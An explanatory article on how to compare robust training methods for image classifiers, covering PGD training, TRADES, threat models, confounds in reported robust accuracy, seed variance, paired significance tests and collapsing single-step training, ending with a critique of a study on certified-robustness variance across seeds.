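# Comparing robust training methods: confounds, seed variance and reporting standards

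## What is compared when two robust training methods are compared

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. When the network is an image classifier, which assigns a label to a picture, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Robust training means training a network to resist such inputs. Researchers have published dozens of methods for doing this with image classifiers and, more recently, some for language models, where the attacker usually rewrites a prompt instead of changing pixels. The usual evidence for a new method is a table showing that its network is a few percentage points more accurate under attack than networks trained with older methods. To judge such a table, a reader has to know what each number measures and what besides the method affected it.

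### The min-max objective, PGD training and TRADES

Most of these methods are forms of adversarial training: training a model on inputs altered by an attack so that it resists such attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work takes as its baseline. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the network's average error small. Their version looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has done the worst thing allowed to each image:

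$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. The loss $L$ grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the change $\delta$ to the image, from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that increases the loss most, and in the outer minimum the trainer looks for weights for which even that change does little damage.

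Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For each training image it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the image.
2. Compute, for every pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction.
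4. Pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network's weights on the altered image with its correct label.

One step of the attack is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ projects the result back onto the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$. "PGD training" below means adversarial training with this attack. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 and limited the change to each pixel to 8, on a scale from 0 to 255.

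The same attack is also used to test the finished network, so its strength affects both training and evaluation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. However, PGD at its usual settings still misses some adversarial examples. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a PGD-trained network in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. It classified 53.6% of test images correctly under 10-step PGD and 48.5% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the field uses as a standard test.

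TRADES, the best-known variant, changes the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from a simple split. If a network gets an image wrong under attack, either it had the image wrong already, or it had it right but the image lay so close to the decision boundary (the surface where the network's answer switches from one label to another) that an allowed change carries it across. TRADES has one term for each kind of failure:

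$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(X), Y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} L(f(X), f(X'))\Big]$$

$f(X)$ is the network's output on the unaltered image $X$, $Y$ is the correct label, and $X'$ is an altered image within distance $\epsilon$ of $X$. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the output when the image is altered, and does not use the correct label. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

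The weight in TRADES makes a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. TRADES can therefore produce a range of networks, and a single TRADES number in a table reflects one choice of weight. On the larger network in their main comparison, TRADES scored 88.6% on unaltered images and 49.1% under attack with weight 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% with weight 6. The PGD-trained baseline scored 87.3% and 47.0%. So the advantage of TRADES under attack is about 2 points or nearly 10, depending on the weight, and the larger advantage comes with a 2.4-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images.

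### Threat models and the three accuracies

These figures mean little without a threat model, which states what an attacker may change and know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. For images, the capability is usually defined by a cap on how much each pixel may change, written as an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$. A white-box attacker knows the network and all its weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and may only be able to query the network. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box testing became the common choice because it permits the strongest attacks.

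A single network's measured robustness can vary widely with what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model with 7-step PGD, using the same limit on the size of the changes each time. The model classified 50.0% of images correctly when the attacker had full access to it, 64.2% when the changes were computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had received only ordinary training. With no attack, it classified 87.3% correctly. In a table, the three results under attack could be mistaken for those of a weak, a decent and an excellent defence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the general rule that attack success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

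Most image experiments in this literature use CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limit is 8/255, meaning that the attacker may shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. (Zhang and colleagues used 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255, and later papers treat the two as equal.) The limit has to be small because an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, as Mądry and colleagues point out. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not keep to pixel limits, but they argue that the setting is precise enough to test and that a network that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

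Within a threat model, papers report up to three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which there is a proof that the network classifies the image correctly under every change the threat model allows.

The true share of images that are safe against every allowed change lies between robust accuracy, which is measured under attack, and the share proven safe. An attack that finds a damaging change shows that the image is unsafe, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe, because a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy counts all the safe images plus any unsafe ones on which the attack failed, so it is an upper bound. The share proven safe is a lower bound. To keep the computation manageable,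 most verifiers (programs that search for such proofs) consider a set of outputs somewhat larger than the attacker can reach. An image that passes is safe, but one that fails may be safe too, and some computations run out of time. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, compares verifiers and counts any image without a proof after 60 seconds as not robust. One verifier there certified 0% of images on some networks, although every network in the comparison kept at least 19% accuracy under PGD.

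In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) closed most of the gap between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy for small networks. They rewrote the network as an exact optimisation problem and used a solver to either find a damaging change to each image or prove that none exists. One CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 27.07%, which fell to 23.48% under PGD at 8/255. The solver found damaging changes that PGD had missed, lowering the upper bound on robust accuracy to 22.71%. It also proved 22.40% of images safe, against 21.48% for the best earlier proof. The remaining 0.31% of images are undecided because the solver hit its time limit.

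PGD overestimated that network's robust accuracy by about one percentage point. On a classifier of handwritten digits with a much looser limit, the same authors found a robust accuracy of 60.8% under PGD, while the true value was 51.0%.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, so comparing two such figures does not establish which network is more robust. If the attack works badly on one network, that network looks better. Some defences cause this by making gradients useless to the attacker while the damaging changes remain, a problem Carlini and colleagues discuss as gradient masking. Lower bounds have the same weakness, since Tjeng and colleagues found that verifiers needing less computation give weak results on networks that were not trained with those verifiers in mind. The bounds establish an order only if one network's certified accuracy exceeds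 the other's accuracy under attack, with the same test images and perturbation limit.

### What goes into a reported number

A reported accuracy depends not only on the training method but also on the training data, the network's architecture, the optimiser and its settings, the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the checkpoint (the saved state of the run whose accuracy is reported), the seed that fixes the random choices, the attack, and the test images. Pang and colleagues compared the published settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batches held between 32 and 256 images. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, took three different values. Only two of the 21 methods stopped training early.

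Differences of this kind can change the result as much as a new method is supposed to. The table below collects pairs of results from Pang and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues, and Rice, Wong and Kolter's *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). All are for PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, and the method is the same within each pair.

| What changes | First setting | Second setting | Robust accuracy | Source |
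|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | standard set | 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 53.3% → 59.8% | Rice and colleagues |
| Architecture | ResNet-18 | the larger WRN-34-10 | 53.6% → 56.6% | Pang and colleagues |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with momentum | Adam | 53.6% → 48.9% | Pang and colleagues |
| Batch size, learning rate fixed | 128 | 512 | 56.6% → 50.2% | Pang and colleagues |
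| Checkpoint | best during training | end of training | 56.8% → 48.6% | Rice and colleagues |
| Test attack | a single gradient step | 20-step PGD | 56.1% → 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |

The table has no row for the seed because its effect is the spread in results across repeated runs, and most papers report only one training run. The seed determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and the random starting points of the attack. The test images can also affect the result twice, if researchers use them both to choose the checkpoint and to score it.

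### Model, method and mechanism claims

A confound is a difference between two compared runs, other than the method, that could explain the result. How much a confound matters depends on what the paper claims. Papers on robust training usually make three claims at once, as TRADES does.

The model claim is that a particular trained network is robust. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network with weight 6 kept 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and 56.43% when they raised the attack to 1,000 steps. Anyone who has the network can check this without knowing how it was trained. The method claim is that TRADES produces more robust networks than PGD training does. The evidence for it is that the TRADES network kept 56.61% accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the PGD-trained network. The mechanism claim is that TRADES does better because the second term of its loss pushes the decision boundary away from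 the data.

According to Pang and colleagues' list, the TRADES run and the original PGD run used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but they stopped at different points. PGD training ran for 200 epochs. For TRADES, Zhang and colleagues give 100 epochs in their paper, but their released code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. Rice and colleagues found that robust test accuracy peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as adversarial training continues, an effect called robust overfitting. The TRADES figure therefore came from near the peak of its run, while the PGD figure came from the end of a long decline. When Rice and colleagues ran PGD training again and took the best checkpoint, it reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack, a percentage point above the TRADES figure.

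The claim about the model still holds, since rerunning the baseline doesn't change how robust the TRADES network is. The claim about the method loses its support, because the choice of when to stop training could account for the whole gap of nearly 10 points. The rerun doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, and it had confounds of its own. It used a higher weight decay, and Rice and colleagues describe their network as the same architecture but give its depth as 28, while Zhang and colleagues report 34.

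The sweep of the trade-off weight partly supports the mechanism claim. As the weight rose, the share of images that the network gets right but that an attack can flip (clean accuracy minus robust accuracy) fell from about 65% to about 31%. The second term therefore seems to move the boundary away from the data, at least as far as PGD can detect. But PGD training also does this, and the sweep gives no reason to think that TRADES does it any better.

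Confounds can also make a new method look worse than it is. Pang and colleagues warn that a comparison based on released code or checkpoints will underrate effective methods if their authors trained them with poor settings.

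## How much robust accuracy varies by chance

Even if a rerun of the TRADES comparison removed every confound, so that both methods used the same network, settings and stopping point, chance would still affect the two robust accuracies. Two runs of PGD training that differ only in their seed rarely score exactly the same. An attack that fails from one random starting point may succeed from another, and a different set of test images would give a different percentage. These three sources of chance differ a good deal in size, and repeating the training doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of test images.

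### The finite test set

Researchers use the test set to estimate $p$, the share of all pictures of that kind on which the network withstands the attack. Each randomly drawn test picture counts as a success with probability $p$. One such draw has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent draws has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and $p$, is the square root of that:

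$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so at 50% robust accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000} = 0.005$, or 0.5 percentage points. Some researchers attack only 1,000 images to save time, which raises the standard error to 1.6 points. With 100 prompts for a language model, it would be 5 points. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so even a full CIFAR-10 evaluation has a margin of error of about one point either way.

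Papers normally test both networks on the same images, which makes the difference between their accuracies less noisy than it would be with separate test sets. With separate sets, the variances would add, and the difference would have a standard error of 0.7 points, too large to detect most published gains. On a shared set, many images are easy for both networks or too hard for both. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that networks trained with different methods agree closely on which images they withstand, with a mean rank correlation of 0.82. Images on which two networks agree cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so the difference depends only on the discordant images, which one network classifies correctly under attack and the other does not.

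Let $b$ be the number of images that only network A gets right, and $c$ the number that only network B gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. Each image contributes $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ to it, which gives a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With 10,000 images, $b = 350$ and $c = 250$, network A is ahead by 100 images, or 1.0 point. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{600-1}/10{,}000$, or 0.24 points, so the lead is about four standard errors and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points and no clear result. McNemar's test applies the same reasoning. If the networks were equally robust, A and B would be equally likely to be the correct one on each of the 600 discordant images, and a split at least as uneven as 350 to 250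 would occur about once in 20,000 tries.

With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the split would be 35 to 25. The lead would still be 1.0 point, but its standard error would be 0.77 points, too large to tell which network is more robust.

This test requires each network's result on every image, because $b$ and $c$ can't be calculated from two accuracies in a table. It compares two particular networks, so it supports a model claim. Whether the result is also evidence about the training methods depends on how much robust accuracy varies with the seed.

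### The attack's random starts

Testers often run PGD from several random starting points and count an attack on an image as successful if any start succeeds. Suppose that half of all possible starts succeed on 100 of the 10,000 test images, while on every other image either all starts succeed or none do. One start per image breaks 50 of the 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 images, or 0.05 points of robust accuracy. Two starts break 75 on average, which lowers robust accuracy by another 0.25 points, five times that standard deviation. Comparisons between papers that use different numbers of restarts are therefore confounded, and averaging over repeated runs won't remove the confound.

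Attack randomness seems to have very little effect on accuracy measured with AutoAttack. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) ran nine attacks three times each on eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and averaged the results. The nine included AutoAttack and, run separately, one of its four component attacks. On two of the networks, the component alone gave an accuracy 0.01 points lower than full AutoAttack. This could not happen if both had made the same random choices, because AutoAttack includes the component, so the discrepancy gives some idea of the noise. On seven of the networks, counting an image as lost if any of the nine attacks succeeded lowered the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.05 points. The remaining network, made with plain PGD training, dropped from 47.3% to 38.8%, which is far too much for random starts to explain and suggests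 a weak test. This indirect evidence suggests that random choices in the attack shift the measured accuracy of a well-tested network by a few hundredths of a point.

### Spread across training seeds

The training seed has a larger effect. A few papers on adversarial training have repeated their runs and reported the spread. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compares PGD training with a version that penalises a network for giving different answers to two attacked variants of the same picture. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) replaces the usual all-or-nothing labels with softer ones computed from a running average of the network's weights. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 (a dataset with 100 classes)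 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports three runs for each of four methods, against an attacker who can change only a few pixels.

| Training method | Runs | Test attack | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 5 | AutoAttack | 40.71% | 0.28 | Tack and colleagues |
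| PGD training with consistency penalty | 5 | AutoAttack | 48.87% | 0.14 | Tack and colleagues |
| PGD training | 5 | 100-step PGD | 52.60% | 0.20 | Wu, Wang and Chen |
| PGD training with softened labels | 5 | 100-step PGD | 54.91% | 0.14 | Wu, Wang and Chen |
| Self-distillation, uneven classes | 5 | PGD | 22.31% | 0.15 | *Long-tailed Adversarial Training* |
| Four methods for sparse attacks | 3 each | sparse version of AutoAttack | 61.2% to 65.5% | 0.2 to 0.7 | *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks* |

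(Wu, Wang and Chen print 0.18 and 0.13, because they divide the squared deviations by the number of runs. The table divides by one less than that, the usual correction for a small sample.)

For stable multi-step training, a reasonable guess for the standard deviation of robust accuracy is about 0.2 points. The main gains reported by Tack and colleagues and by Wu, Wang and Chen are much larger. The softened labels add 2.3 points on average, and their worst run (54.73%) beats the best run of plain PGD training (52.80%).

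Tack and colleagues report a gap of 8.2 points between their method and the baseline, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the baseline used only random crops and flips of the training images, while the new method also used a much richer set of image alterations. In their breakdown, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD rises from 44.9% to 55.2% with the richer alterations alone, and to 56.4% with the consistency penalty added. Most of the gain therefore comes from the alterations. Running five seeds helps measure the gap precisely but doesn't identify its cause. The gap also depends on the choice of checkpoint, and shrinks to 1.4 points when the methods are compared at their best checkpoints.

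The spreads are rough estimates. With five runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about 0.12 to 0.58. Wu, Wang and Chen take their method's smaller spread as a sign of greater stability, but the measured spreads of two methods with the same true spread would differ by at least as large a ratio about half the time.

Results from other kinds of training can vary far more. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences meant to stop people from fine-tuning a language model to be harmful. On the first seed, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 and the other defence scored 27.5 (lower is better). On the remaining two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9 while the other defence stayed near 24.6, so the ranking from the first seed was wrong. Certified accuracy can vary even more, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points over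 ten seeds in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

### How many runs a half-point gain needs

Many claimed gains are about half a point. Suppose that each method has a seed standard deviation of $s$ and that the true gain is $\Delta$. The difference between two averages of $m$ runs each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, $\Delta$ has to be about 2.8 of these standard errors, which gives

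$$m \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

When the number of runs is small, researchers need one or two more, because they have to estimate $s$ from the same runs. With that correction, detecting a half-point gain takes about three runs per method when $s$ is 0.14, four when it is 0.20 and six when it is 0.28. It takes more than thirty when $s$ is 0.7, the largest spread in the table.

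One run per method is too few. If two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of 0.20 points, their single runs will differ by half a point or more about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.28 points, this rises to 21%.

A paper can show this uncertainty by printing a confidence interval for each mean. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) does so for adversarially trained text classifiers, with three seeds per setting. It averages each seed's results over the test suites first, so that the sample size is the number of training runs, and then computes

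$$\bar z \pm t_{0.975,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean over the seeds. The multiplier $t$ is 4.3 for three runs and 2.8 for five. With $s = 0.2$, increasing the number of runs from three to five halves the interval from ±0.5 points to ±0.25.

Pan's results show how close leading methods can be. Among the 19 existing methods in his table, which train against a fast, single-step attack or something similar, the best six on CIFAR-10 score between 49.4% and 50.1% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.22 points. His own method averages 50.45% over four seeds, 0.35 points above the best existing method. Assuming that method was also run four times, the lead is 2.6 standard errors, just past the significance threshold of about 2.45 for samples of that size. This is suggestive, but he also chose the weights in his loss by trying several values.

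### Reporting the best of several seeds

If researchers train a network several times and report the best run, they overstate what the method usually achieves. On average, the highest of $k$ draws from a normal distribution is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for $k=2$, 0.85 for $k=3$, 1.16 for $k=5$ and 1.54 for $k=10$. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the best of five runs exceeds the mean by an average of 0.23 points, and the best of ten by 0.31. If it is 0.7 points, the best of three exceeds the mean by about 0.6, more than the half-point improvement that a paper might report.

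The reruns by Wu, Wang and Chen fit this arithmetic. The best of the five runs exceeds the mean by 0.20 points for PGD training and by 0.22 for their method. In both cases the best run is the first, and its clean accuracy matches the one in the paper's main table, so the headline figures probably come from the best run of each method. This does not affect the comparison, because the gap between the methods is 2.3 points whether we compare best runs or means, but it would if only the new method's figure were the best of several runs.

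Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for lucky seeds on a much larger scale, using ordinary training and no attacks. He trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds each. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but the worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Training 500 networks for longer raised the mean to 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and the spread stopped narrowing once accuracy levelled off. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks gave standard deviations of about 0.1 points and gaps of up to nearly half a point between the best and worst seeds. Picard thinks this last figure may be too low, because all the runs of a network began from the same pretrained weights.

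Hardly anybody tries 10,000 seeds on purpose, but Picard worries that researchers do something similar without noticing. Each time they adjust a setting and retrain, they also get a new random result, so if they keep whatever scores higher, they are partly selecting for luck. Reviewers who favour high scores add to the effect. Picard claims that many published gains are overstated, not that the methods fail, and he asks authors to report the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds.

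Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, looked at 85 recent papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. Fixing a single seed, for example, lets others replicate a result but doesn't show whether it is typical. Bethard recommends optimising the seed as one would the learning rate, which makes sense only if some seeds really do produce better networks.

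### Whether a lucky seed gives a better network

Picard took the stable spread in accuracy after convergence to mean that some seeds are intrinsically better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that this mostly fails to hold for ordinary training. He trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times for 64 epochs. Test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test set into two halves. If some seeds gave better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

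His explanation is that the runs make nearly independent errors. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test image $i$ wrong. If a mistake on one image says nothing about mistakes on the others, a run's score behaves like the average of $n$ separate biased coin flips, with variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in the networks' accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test images came, which Jordan estimated at 0.033 points. On this evidence, the best of his seeds scored higher by chance on those particular 10,000 images and would have no advantage on new ones.

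There are exceptions. When he trained for only 4 epochs, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points, almost all of the 0.56 he measured on the test set. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large was unstable, with a real spread of 2.08 points, so searching for good seeds could help there. Networks also differed more when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the real standard deviation was 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on the normal test images.

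Jordan didn't test networks under attack, so we don't know whether the 0.2 points seen in adversarial training are also mostly test-set luck. They may not be, because an attacker alters the inputs separately for each network, so two networks never face quite the same inputs, and because adversarial training is harder to stabilise than ordinary training.

Counting the attacked images on which two runs disagree would help show whether test-set luck explains the spread between seeds. If each run misclassifies image $i$ with probability $\varepsilon_i$, two runs disagree on it with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. If errors are independent across images, a seed standard deviation of 0.2 points on 10,000 images implies that two runs should disagree on about 800 of them. If they do, test-set luck can account for the whole spread. If they disagree on only 300, it accounts for just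 0.12 points, and some seeds must be producing more robust networks than others.

What a single pair of runs can show depends on whether Jordan's result carries over to attacked images. With 800 discordant images, the paired standard error is 0.28 points, which matches the standard deviation expected for the difference between two runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points each. So if the result carries over, the paired test already accounts for variation between seeds, and one run per method supports a claim about the methods as they were trained. If it doesn't, the variance between seeds is additional, and only more training runs can measure it.

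Running more seeds reduces only part of the error. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error of 0.50 points combines about 0.20 from the random seed with 0.46 from the choice of test images (their squares add up). Averaging over a hundred seeds would nearly eliminate the 0.20 but would not change the 0.46. Comparing two methods on the same images removes much of the error from image choice, since a test set that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other.

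### When training sometimes collapses

All of this assumes that a method's runs cluster around a typical value, which is sometimes false for single-step adversarial training. This form of training takes less compute because it replaces the repeated gradient steps of PGD with a single step, known as FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work well, but also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. To deal with this, they checked PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopped when it fell. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the collapse still happens "on occasion" with the recommended settings. Researchers have since tried other fixes, including more random noise, adaptive step sizes and extra penalties, which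 *SORA* (2026) surveys.

In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. When he saved the network every 25 batches, he found that the drop took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose meanwhile, and the network kept resisting the single-step attack used in training, so the collapse was not visible in the training loop.

Averages are misleading for methods that collapse in some runs. Pan trained his own single-step method four times without any safeguard. Two runs reached 50.7% under AutoAttack, and two collapsed. The mean of the four is 29.1%, which implies about 7.5% for each collapsed run and a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. No run scored near 29%. A user needs to know that the method reaches about 50.7% when it works and that it failed in two runs out of four, but the mean and standard deviation show neither.

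The same pattern probably explains one of the strangest rows in Pan's table. The method ELLE scores 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points under AutoAttack, and 39.8% with a standard deviation of 12.8 points under a second attack. Both results are consistent with three runs, two of which scored about 47% under both attacks, while the third collapsed to about 3% under AutoAttack and 25% under the second attack. If this reconstruction is right, most of the seven-point difference between the two means comes from the collapsed run.

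A small standard deviation doesn't mean that training was stable, either. Plain FGSM training scores 37.3% in the same table with a standard deviation of 0.3, although all three of Pan's own reruns collapsed around epoch 20. This is probably because the benchmark reports the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which comes from before the collapse.

For methods like these, a paper should report the number of runs and how many collapsed, and summarise the surviving runs separately. Few papers train enough networks to estimate the failure rate precisely. Pan added a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy drops sharply, and none of his four protected CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. As he points out, a method that fails 53% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing four clean runs in a row. To show with the same confidence that the failure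 rate is below 5%, he would need 59 runs without a collapse.

The comparison with the unprotected method is weak for the same reason. If the safeguard did nothing, two failures among eight runs would both be in the unprotected group about one time in five. His better evidence comes from running one seed with two settings of the safeguard. The runs were identical up to epoch 18. With the more sensitive setting, the reset came in time and the network finished at 50.6%, but with the other setting it came an epoch later and the network finished at 7.9%.

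Even a count of collapsed runs can miss some. One of Pan's failed runs kept high PGD accuracy on the validation images but lost its robustness on the test set, and no validation measure he knows of would have detected the failure.

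## Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

The spread of nearly 29 points in certified accuracy mentioned above is more than a hundred times the typical spread for PGD training. It comes from *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, in which Minh Le and Phuong Cao conclude that published results on certified robustness are "likely unconvincing". Most of those results concern networks built or trained to be easy to prove safe, so it matters whether Le and Cao measured networks of that kind.

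### The experiment

Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ten more on a dataset from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where the task is to tell whether a picture of the surface of Mars shows frost. The ten runs on each dataset differed only in their seeds, which were 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each run stopped once its test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for the frost pictures.

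They then took the first 100 test images of each dataset and ran α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021. It had five minutes per image to prove that no change within a given radius would alter the network's answer. (By their definition a wrong answer that cannot be altered also counts, so the result is not quite certified accuracy, and on the frost pictures the two could differ noticeably.)

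| Dataset | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
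| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

Clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points on MNIST, and Le and Cao note that the certified share varied 360 to 500 times as much. That ratio means little, because they stopped every run just after it crossed the same accuracy threshold, which keeps the clean accuracies close together. The networks may also differ in more than their seed, because a run that reaches 99.4% early gets less training than one that reaches it late, and the length of training could affect how easy a network is to certify.

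### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

The last column of the table comes from a test modelled on Jordan's. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves of 50 and correlated the ten networks' scores on one half with their scores on the other. Their summary gives minimum correlations of 96.6% and 31.1%, which match their table, but their discussion of earlier work gives 96.3% and 45.5%. The 96.3% figure isn't in that table, and 45.5% is the frost value at radius 0.0007. This inconsistency doesn't affect the argument.

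On MNIST, the seeds that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, so the networks really differ in how many images the verifier can certify. If the correlation between halves is $r$, a share $2r/(1+r)$ of the variance in the full 100-image score would carry over to new images. For MNIST that share is at least 98%. Jordan found the opposite for clean accuracy. The MNIST result also weakens Le and Cao's warning against picking the best seed, at least for someone who needs one certifiable digit classifier and checks it on new images.

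They read the low correlations on the frost images as a sign that certified robustness generalises poorly. A simpler explanation is that the frost networks barely differ. Chance alone can give scores on 100 images a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measured spread is only 4.9 to 6.3 at five of the six radii. Scores on halves of 50 images are noisier still, so they can't rank networks this close together. The correlation is also very imprecise with only ten networks, and the value of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

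### Ordinary training, a steep curve and a time limit

Test-set luck therefore can't explain the MNIST spread. But Le and Cao trained these networks with the usual classification loss and a standard optimiser. They rotated some training images by up to 10 degrees but used no attacks and no bounds on the network's outputs, so nothing in the training pushed the ten networks towards the same degree of robustness.

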